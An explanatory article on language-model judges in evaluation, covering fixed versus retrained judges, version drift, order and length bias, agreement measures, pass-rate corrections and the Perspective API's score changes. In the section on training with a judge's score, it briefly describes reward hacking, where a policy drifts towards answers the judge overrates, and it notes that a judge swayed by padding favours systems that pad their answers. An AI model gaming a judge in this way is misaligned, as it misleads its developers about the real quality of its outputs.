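# Fixed and retrained judges in language-model evaluation

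## What is a language-model judge, and how can it change?

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, that grades or compares the outputs of other models. The practice, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Those counts often track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks, as Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) note in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. A judge can grade free text against whatever criteria its operator writes down.

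Judges now supply scores for benchmark tables, alarms for product dashboards and rewards for training new models. A judge is software with versions and settings, so its operator can keep it fixed or retrain it. A fixed judge keeps the same weights, prompt and settings throughout the period of comparison or training. Its scores stay on one scale, but it may become outdated as the models it grades improve. The operator of a retrained judge updates its weights on new outputs or new labels. This may help the judge keep up with those models, but its scores no longer stay on one scale.

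### One answer through a judge

Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and a model answers that the Moon orbits the Earth and that the Earth's shadow covers part of it. The answer is partly wrong, because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. To grade the answer, the operator puts it in a prompt for the judge. A typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), tells the judge to act as an expert evaluator and rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It includes the question and the response, and asks for some reasoning followed by a line that begins "Score:". Some operators add a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

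The judge then generates a written verdict, such as "Clear, but 1 of the 2 claims is false. Score: 3." Ordinary code, called the parser, extracts the score from this text. The parser in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for a whole number from 1 to 10 directly after "Score:" and would return 3. A rule that accepts the first free-standing number in range, like the one in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), would return 1.

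Parsers also differ in what they do when they find no verdict. *Inside the Unfair Judge* drops such cases from the analysis. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels them "unknown" and counts them as failures, though none of its 72,620 verdicts needed that label. In an experiment where pairs of judges debated, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. The code did not log how often this happened, so the paper does not attribute the large accuracy gains it measured to the debate.

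### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The Moon example is pointwise scoring: one answer goes in and one number comes out. In pairwise comparison the judge receives two answers and picks the better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, write this as

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V̂),

where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the answers, C is an optional written explanation and V̂ is the verdict. They describe it as the dominant way of using judges. A pairwise verdict needs no numerical scale, but it leaves open whether either answer is any good. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) accordingly links pairwise ranking with the collection of preferences, and pointwise scoring with work that needs absolute judgments, such as grading students against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

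Judges also differ in where their criteria come from. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with its criteria in the prompt, so its operator can adapt it to a new task by editing the prompt. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on examples of judging. Singh and colleagues built their examples from Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. They paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model, sampled several explanations and verdicts for each pair from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and sorted these responses by whether the verdict was correct. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate the responses with correct verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make those responses more probable relative to the ones with incorrect verdicts. Other groups use reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge when its own verdict matches the known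 answer and needs no explanations from a teacher model. Fine-tuning is appealing because a small fine-tuned judge can match a much larger prompted one.

A gold label is the verdict that evaluators treat as correct. It may be a known answer, or it may come from people or from a stronger model that the evaluators trust.

### The parts of a judge

A judge consists of its weights (the numbers that training sets), its prompt, its sampling settings and its parsing rule. Changing any of these can change the measurement, though by very different amounts.

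The cleanest test of the weights comes from Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They gave successive versions of three openly downloadable models the same machine-learning research proposals under the same prompt. Their account of what can happen starts from a simple model of a judge's score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of proposal x on separate criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the importance of each criterion, b for overall leniency, and g for the step that turns the result into a reported score. If only b changes, every score moves in the same direction. Qwen 3.6 came close to this, grading about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. If w changes, some proposals change rank. Gemma 4, for example, was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If g flattens, different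 proposals get the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote explanations specific to each proposal. As a result, 59% of the top-30% selection changed from version 3.1. Two of the three transitions moved towards leniency, so newer models do not always grade more harshly.

Changing only the scoring scale in a judge's prompt can change its scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the numerical range the judge used, then rescaled all scores to 0–100. On the same answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, GPT-5-mini averaged 97.4 with a 0-to-5 scale, 93.3 with a 0-to-10 scale and 89.9 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The last scale is a stress test that few would deploy. The four-point gap between the two everyday scales is more worrying, because evaluators commonly treat such scales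 as equivalent after rescaling. On MATH-500, where the answers are checkable, switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved the average by only 0.3.

Sampling settings affect single verdicts more than aggregate results. The main setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), agreement with the reference labels, an aggregate measure, varied by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. The providers' interfaces did not allow a temperature of zero for the commercial judges in that study.

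The best evidence on parsing comes from multiple-choice tests, which involve no judge model but use the same kind of code. According to *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), eleven of the thirteen released grading programs for the benchmark MMAD keep the last matching letter in an answer, and two keep the first. This choice made no difference to the scores of the models the developers built the benchmark for, but it changed the measured accuracy of a reasoning model, which generates working before its answer, by 9.5 points.

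### How a judge changes over time

A judge can change without the operator's knowledge. Many judges run on a provider's servers, and the operator calls them by a model name. The provider can put a new version behind that name without any change to the operator's code. Judge drift is a change over time in the scores a judge gives to the same outputs. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, explains that when a company monitors its product with a judge and the score falls, the company cannot tell from its dashboard whether the product has got worse or the judge has changed. Researchers face the same problem. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* acknowledges that there was no way to verify that the versions behind the model names used in its experiments were identical.

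Operators also replace judges deliberately, usually expecting the new one to be better. Yang and colleagues compared adjacent models along two upgrade paths, one to larger Qwen3 models and the other to newer MiniMax releases. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of adversarial answer pairs, from 0.463 to 0.617. None of the nine comparisons between adjacent MiniMax releases showed a statistically significant gain.

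Prompt revision changes a judge's instructions but not its weights. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this for judges that check the short texts explaining why it recommends a title. The prompt is fixed except for the rubric, and the judge returns a pass or fail label with a reason. Another model is given the cases where the label or reason differs from the human raters' and proposes a new rubric. The Netflix team calls this training, but the weights do not change, so the judge is neither fixed nor retrained in the sense used here. Netflix's experts sometimes revise the human raters' guidelines too. The gold labels then change along with the judge, which makes comparisons with last month's figures unreliable.

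Retraining changes a judge's weights and is often done at intervals. Singh and colleagues simulated this by training judges on answers from older, weaker models, then giving them one more pass of training on answers from stronger ones.

In the most extreme case, the judge changes along with the policy, the model being trained. Silva and colleagues describe two such methods. In Self-Rewarding, a single model generates answers and grades them, so every update to the policy also updates the judge. Meta-Rewarding also has the model compare its own judgments, and uses the better and worse ones to train its judging by DPO.

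### What each use demands

Ranking models on a benchmark requires scoring them all with the same version of the judge. A judge that is uniformly too lenient does little harm to the ranking if it grades every model. Changing the judge causes problems when a table mixes scores from before and after the change, or when the new judge ranks answers in a different order.

When a judge monitors a product, a uniform shift in its scores matters because it moves outputs across the threshold for passing. One kind of error can also do more harm than the other. In a five-week trial at Netflix, judges graded hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. The system sent a rejected text back to the generating model with the judge's reason, up to three times, and then dropped it. A bad text that passed would reach subscribers, whereas a good one that failed led only to a retry or a missing explanation, so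 Kong and colleagues weighted detecting bad texts three times as heavily as passing good ones. The texts to be judged also change as new titles enter the catalogue. The team checked the judges against about 300 human-rated examples a week, and the judges stayed within the range of the human raters throughout the trial.

Rewarding a policy in training is the hardest use of a judge, because the policy adapts to the judge. In reinforcement learning from a judge's score, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates new answers, and the process repeats over many prompts. Trainers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the policy π maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where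 r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Only differences between scores affect the updates, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a judge that gives every answer the same score gives the policy no information about which answers are better. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, training pushes the policy towards it, a failure known as reward hacking.

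The judge in this loop is often a reward model, trained to produce the score that the policy learns to raise. Developers commonly fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the predicted probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that such a model usually gives no explanation, and that its criteria come from its training data instead of a prompt. A prompted judge can also supply the score, and Kong and colleagues suggest theirs as a future reward model.

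### Measures of agreement and error

The table holds invented verdicts by one judge on 100 answers, of which people labelled 80 good and 20 bad.

| Gold label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Bad | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, here (78 + 8)/100, or 86%, but a judge that passed every answer would reach 80%. The true-positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes (78/80, or 97.5%), and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that it passes (12/20, or 60%). Kong and colleagues report the same information as recall, which is the true-positive rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Some safety evaluations count "harmful" as the positive class, so their true-positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge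 flags. Readers therefore need to check which class each evaluation treats as positive.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected if judge and people handed out their passes and fails independently,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

In the table, p_e is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so κ = 0.12/0.26, or about 0.46. A κ of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of one means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two raters or repeated runs of one judge.

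The Matthews correlation treats the two columns of pass/fail labels as variables and correlates them. With TP and FP for the good and bad answers that the judge passes, and FN and TN for the good and bad answers that it fails, the formula is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

which gives 600/1200 = 0.50. It runs from −1 to 1.

The mix of good and bad answers affects most of these figures. If the judge kept the same true- and false-positive rates but graded a set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, its accuracy would drop to about 69% and its kappa to 0.38. Failures made up 54% of Netflix's initial benchmark, far more than in live traffic, and Kong and colleagues warn against reading its results as live defect rates.

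AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires scores rather than pass/fail labels. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that became uniformly stricter would keep the same AUC while failing more answers. Kim and colleagues use AUC to compare how well seventeen judges tell good answers from bad.

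Pairwise judges need one more measure because some favour whichever answer comes first. Singh and colleagues define consistent accuracy as the share of pairs for which the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero on consistent accuracy, but 50% on ordinary accuracy if the right answer came first half the time. A judge that guessed independently on each showing would score 25% on consistent accuracy, so a score below 50% is not necessarily worse than chance. Before any training as a judge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.8% on the weaker models' solutions to mathematics problems held out from training.

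## How reliable is a judge that does not change?

A fixed judge can still give inconsistent or wrong verdicts. Its verdict on the same answers may vary randomly between runs, but repeated runs can average this out. It may also favour an answer for a reason unrelated to quality, such as its position or length, and repeated runs do not correct this bias. Comparing the judge's verdicts with gold labels shows how often it is wrong for any reason, including lack of knowledge of the subject.

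### Random variation between runs

Abel Yagubyan measured random variation directly in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The experiment used 29 tasks in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature. The flip rate for a question is the share of trials that went against the majority verdict:

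flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie)/N,

where n_A, n_B and n_tie count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie, and N is the number of trials.

The average flip rate was 13.6%. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

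The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If 14% of a question's trials go against the majority, two independent runs will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The flip rate also measures inconsistency rather than error, because the majority verdict may itself be wrong. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes per run, but that figure counts inconsistent outcomes.

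Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more reliable, with diminishing returns. One run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and eleven runs 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs fell short of 95%. Scores from 1 to 10 also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the same answer, so if one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9 in single runs, that is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

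These figures come from two small models made by one company. The answers were also close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges would probably flip less often on pairs with a clear winner.

Some evaluations hide this variation by asking the judge once about each pair and saving the verdict. The main experiments in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) did this. In a later check, the judge's probability of preferring a given item was between 0.2 and 0.8 for 43% of pairs. Saving the verdicts made the results reproducible, but many of those verdicts could easily have been different.

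Fixing the prompt also fixes an arbitrary choice of wording. Yagubyan tried a second template with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

### Order and length

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority vote can make a systematic bias worse. Suppose a judge picks the worse of two answers in 62% of runs when that answer comes first. A majority vote over eleven runs, all in that order, would pick it about 80% of the time. Showing the answers in both orders and combining the verdicts is a better use of the extra runs.

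Other preferences are easily mistaken for order bias. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which the paper treats as a preference for the first answer. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so the cause could be self-preference. According to the paper's method section, the order was random, but the results treat A as the answer shown first. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A on 17 questions, which is consistent with chance.

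Evaluators have known about length bias for as long as they have used language-model judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped establish the practice, documented a preference for longer answers as well as order effects. Length bias is harder to correct than order effects because an evaluator cannot swap the lengths of two answers as easily as their positions. A longer answer may also be more complete, so preferring it is not always a mistake.

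Collecting more informative comparisons does little good if the analysis does not correct for the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests this by trying to find the best items in a set with a budget of 120 comparisons. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share of top items found from 0.61 to 0.82 when the ranking model corrected for the bias, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 when it did not.

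### Agreement with people

The usual argument for language-model judges is that they agree with people. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of comparisons in 2023, and people agreed with one another on 81%.

More recent results on everyday preferences are less favorable to judges. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used existing verdicts from 17 judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The judges' majority verdict differed from the user's vote on 34% of items. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste among users, since Yagubyan cites 66% agreement among people on Chatbot Arena.

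Human judges are not a fixed standard either. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions graded by human experts, acknowledges that another group of experts would produce different numbers. It also says the original experts will probably become unavailable over time, which makes it harder to add newer models to the results.

Agreement can also look too high when evaluators measure it on the examples they used to tune the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tuned the prompt of a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. The judge gave the exact reference score on 80% of the 15 tuning repositories, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the tuning repositories, as the description implies, the judge matched the reference score on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

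The labels may explain part of this gap. Senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories. The other 39 were scored by a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so most of the full-set figure measures agreement with another model. Exact agreement is also a strict test on a five-point scale, and the judge's average error was 0.57 points.

Wahi found that rewriting the rubric did not improve the judge. Across five versions of the prompt, exact matches stayed between 23 and 25 out of 54 repositories. They rose to 28 when the judge had to give its reasons before its score. Wahi's explanation is that when the score comes first, the judge writes reasons to justify it. But each figure comes from a single run, and a gain of three to five repositories is weak evidence.

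### Flagging doubtful verdicts

An overall agreement rate does not show which verdicts to distrust. Instance-level reliability scores rank individual verdicts by their risk of being wrong, so that people can check the riskiest ones. The version developed by Ba and colleagues, called SCUR, needs several judges but no gold labels. It uses the probability that each judge gives to answer A winning, both under the original conditions and after changes that should not matter, such as swapping the answers or making the rubric stricter. The underlying model is

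log-odds(A wins) = a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε.

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j follows that preference, and b_j is the judge's general lean towards A. The effect of condition c on the whole panel is δ_c, its extra effect on judge j is κ_jc, and ε is random variation.

SCUR uses this model to predict each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. The risk is higher when the average prediction is close to 50–50 (signal U), when the judges' own confidence is low or does not fit the predictions (C), and when changing the conditions moves the verdicts (S). The method converts each signal to a percentile z among unlabelled items and combines them:

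risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3).

On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose A, but the user had chosen B. The risk score was 0.967, although a simple vote count would have treated a unanimous verdict as the safest kind. The score was high because the verdicts were very sensitive to the judging conditions, which gave a z_S that rounded to 1.000. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482.

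The table shows how often the panel's majority verdict was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half with the lowest risk. The last column uses a simpler measure, the entropy of the panel's average probability, which is highest when that probability is close to 50%.

| Benchmark | Task | Judges | Wrong, all items | Wrong, safest half (SCUR) | Wrong, safest half (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
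| Chatbot Arena | User preferences | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | Detecting invented content | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | Following instructions | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | Following prompts | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

Any sensible measure of uncertainty provides most of the benefit. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the error rate falls from about 27% on all items to 17.4% in the safest half by entropy and 14.7% in the safest half by SCUR. The average AUC for telling wrong verdicts from right ones is 0.702 for SCUR and 0.673 for entropy. The LLMBar and LLMEval² results are rough because the tests used only 83 and 40 items, respectively.

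Judges' own confidence is a poor substitute on hard cases. On LLMBar, the judges' average confidence had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance. SCUR also makes mistakes. About one in five of the Chatbot Arena verdicts it rated safest still contradicted the user, and when all the judges make the same error, there may be no sign of doubt for SCUR to detect. Its scores are also relative, so a risk score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of error.

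### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

Evaluators who know how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct its overall pass rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Let θ be the true share of good answers. With TPR and FPR for the judge's true- and false-positive rates, the observed pass rate is

p = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR = FPR + θ·(TPR − FPR).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

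If a judge passes 90% of correct answers (TPR = 0.90), 20% of incorrect answers (FPR = 0.20) and 62% of all answers, then the share of answers that are correct is θ = (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The raw pass rate is close to the true rate in this example only because the errors nearly cancel. The judge wrongly fails 6% of all answers and wrongly passes 8%. The same judge would pass 83% of answers from a model with 90% good answers, and 41% from a model with 30% good answers. The measured gap between the two models would be 42 points, although the true gap is 60.

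Thresholds need the same adjustment, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains. Suppose a company will tolerate a 5% failure rate, and its judge flags 90% of failures but also 20% of acceptable answers. A product exactly at the limit would have 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 23.5%, of its answers flagged.

In practice, evaluators estimate TPR and FPR from a sample with gold labels, and this adds uncertainty. With n judged answers, plus m₁ good and m₀ bad answers in the labelled sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

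[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

In the example, 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind give a 95% interval of about ±8 points. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term, so the interval would still be about ±6.7 points even with an unlimited number of judged answers. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the pairs as the labelled sample. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

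Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over many answers and adds the average difference between the gold labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the gold labels poorly. PPI++ works much better than the simple formula when the judge is weak. In simulations with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that the simple formula's intervals are roughly ten times as wide as PPI++'s.

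Lee and colleagues show that the simple formula, unlike prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the test set. This advantage matters when evaluators reuse an old labelled sample on new outputs, but it depends on TPR and FPR staying the same.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference magnifies errors in the observed pass rate. An error of 0.02 changes the estimate of θ by about 0.03 if the difference is 0.70, but by 0.20 if it is 0.10. If the difference is zero, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and its pass rate contains no information about θ.

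A judge's true positive rate (TPR) can be close to its false positive rate (FPR). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The difference between TPR and FPR ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 on mathematics but fell as low as 0.09 on biology, with a confidence interval that included zero.

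The judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. On biology, the difference for Mistral Large was 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can then reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge in the earlier example has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 on model A, whose true rate is 0.60. Model B has a true rate of 0.55, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's FPR on them is 0.35. The judge passes 65% of B's answers, and correcting that figure with A's error rates gives 0.65, above A's 0.60.

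Fiedler found a reversal like this on the biology questions, where the corrected comparison ranked the models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. In some simulations, the shared correction gave estimates further from the truth than the raw pass rates. Measuring the error rates separately for each graded model avoids the problem but requires more gold labels. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can also allow the judge's reliability to differ between groups of outputs.

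### How many gold labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what correction can achieve. They consider an evaluator who has n gold labels on randomly chosen answers and any number of judge verdicts, and wants an unbiased estimate of a model's true score. For pass/fail verdicts, no method can be more precise than having

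n/(1 − ρ²)

gold labels and no judge. Here ρ is the Matthews correlation between the verdicts and the gold labels. More verdicts cannot raise this limit, because the evaluator still has to learn the judge's bias from the gold labels.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee a large saving in labels. The invented judge in the earlier table agreed with people 86% of the time, but its Matthews correlation was only 0.50, so it could increase the effective number of labels by at most a third. The judge in the correction example has a ρ² of about 0.50, so it could at most double the effective number.

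For that second judge, the simple correction is only as precise as labelling alone. An evaluator could use 200 gold labels on randomly chosen answers to estimate the judge's error rates and then apply the judge to unlimited answers, or ignore the judge and average the 200 labels. Either way, the interval is about ±6.8 points. Combining the two estimates gives, at best, the precision of 400 labels.

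Lee and colleagues tested seven recent judges against this break-even point. None reached it on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so the saving depends on the task as well as the judge.

The best-known result of Dorner and colleagues is that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve the number of gold labels needed. This holds if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, because ρ² is then at most 0.5. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that agrees with the gold labels 88% of the time is less accurate than one that passes every answer.

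Without gold labels, such a judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks other models against its own answers on questions with two possible answers, and those models get right everything that the judge gets right. The judge then marks a model wrong whenever the model correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong, so the best model receives the lowest score.

The limit of one half assumes that the judge's agreement rate and the graded model's score are comparable measures of capability, which is reasonable only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than producing an answer, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. They also extend the result to judges that report a probability instead of a pass or fail, but only for PPI++. There, a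 judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could reduce the labels needed to a quarter.

The proof also assumes random sampling. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each might help, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments the gain over the same sampling without a judge was rarely more than a factor of two. With pass/fail verdicts, the possible gain on MMLU and MT-Bench was below a factor of two, except when much stronger models judged Llama-2-7B. These experiments used judges from 2024. A newer judge would do better on the same answers, but the limit of one half would apply again whenever the graded models caught up with it.

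Evaluators could save more gold labels if they could reuse them across models. Dorner and colleagues assume that a judge's bias may differ for every model, so each new model needs its own labels. If a fixed judge's TPR and FPR were the same for all models, evaluators could measure them once and correct every later model's pass rate without new labels. Fiedler's biology results are evidence against assuming that these rates stay the same, because the same judge had different error rates on the two models.

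## Why are evaluation judges held fixed, and how is a changed judge detected?

A score depends on both the judge and the system it grades, so a trend in the system's scores is easiest to interpret if the judge stays fixed.

Consider again the system with a true pass rate of 0.60, and the judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. The system scores 0.62. Now suppose the operator switches to a judge that still passes 90% of correct answers but only 10% of incorrect ones. The score becomes

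0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58.

The score has fallen by four points, even though the system is the same and the new judge is better. The switch could also hide real progress. If the system's true pass rate had risen to 0.65 at the same time, the new judge would give it 0.62, the same score as before.

If a fixed judge's error rates are the same on new outputs as on old ones, it shrinks every change in the true pass rate by the same proportion. Its scores then move in the right direction even if they are wrong, so the judge can be useful for tracking a system without being very accurate.

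Evaluators can also keep scores comparable by saving every output and re-scoring all of them whenever the judge changes. This takes more work than holding the judge fixed, and it is impossible if nobody kept the old outputs.

### Replacing a judge with a better one

A larger or newer judge is not always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 and MiniMax judges and found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the task. The table shows the smallest and largest of the four Qwen3 models.

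| Dataset | Task | Examples | Accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Adversarial answer pairs | 419 | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot Arena (sample) | Users' preferences | 1,997 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| PandaLM | General answer pairs | 894 | 0.779 | 0.769 |
| Judge's Verdict | Three-level grading of technical answers | 200 | 0.595 | 0.530 |

The largest model did much better on LLMBar and somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, but no better on the other two. The step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was the only upgrade between neighbouring sizes or releases that brought a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did so only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

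Judges with similar accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable, because two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs could still disagree on up to 40% of them. Their biases may also differ. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Meaningless padding also influenced the small model about four times as strongly as the MiniMax models. If the operator switched from the small Qwen3 judge to a MiniMax one, a system that pads its answers would probably lose some of its lead with the same answers.

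Newer versions of strong commercial judges also use the scale differently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers from ten models. On MT-Bench, the average score was 8.33 out of 10 with the older version and 7.64 with the newer one. Anyone who did not know the judge had changed could mistake that gap for a serious decline in quality.

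Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also ranked the ten models differently on Arena-Hard. Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.78, so the two versions put about five of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Repeated runs of the same version agreed better, with an average τ of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so random variation explains only part of the difference. Another part may come from long answers that the experiment cut off, which the two versions may have treated differently.

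### The Perspective API

One well-documented case of a changing judge is the Perspective API, an online service that scores how toxic a text is. It is a specialised classifier, not a language-model judge, but researchers used it for the same purpose. Its operators retrain it and warn users that scores may change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues re-scored published texts to measure the effect of these updates.

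One of their tests used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers use the prompts to test whether a model will continue them with toxic text. The service rated 21,744 of the prompts as toxic when the dataset came out in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). The dataset originally had 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by 2023 only 5,228 were still in the top quarter.

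The updates also changed the results of HELM, a benchmark that adds new models as they appear. HELM scored each model once, so models that joined at different times were scored by different versions of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the saved outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The main toxicity measure changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. Most of the changes were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top.

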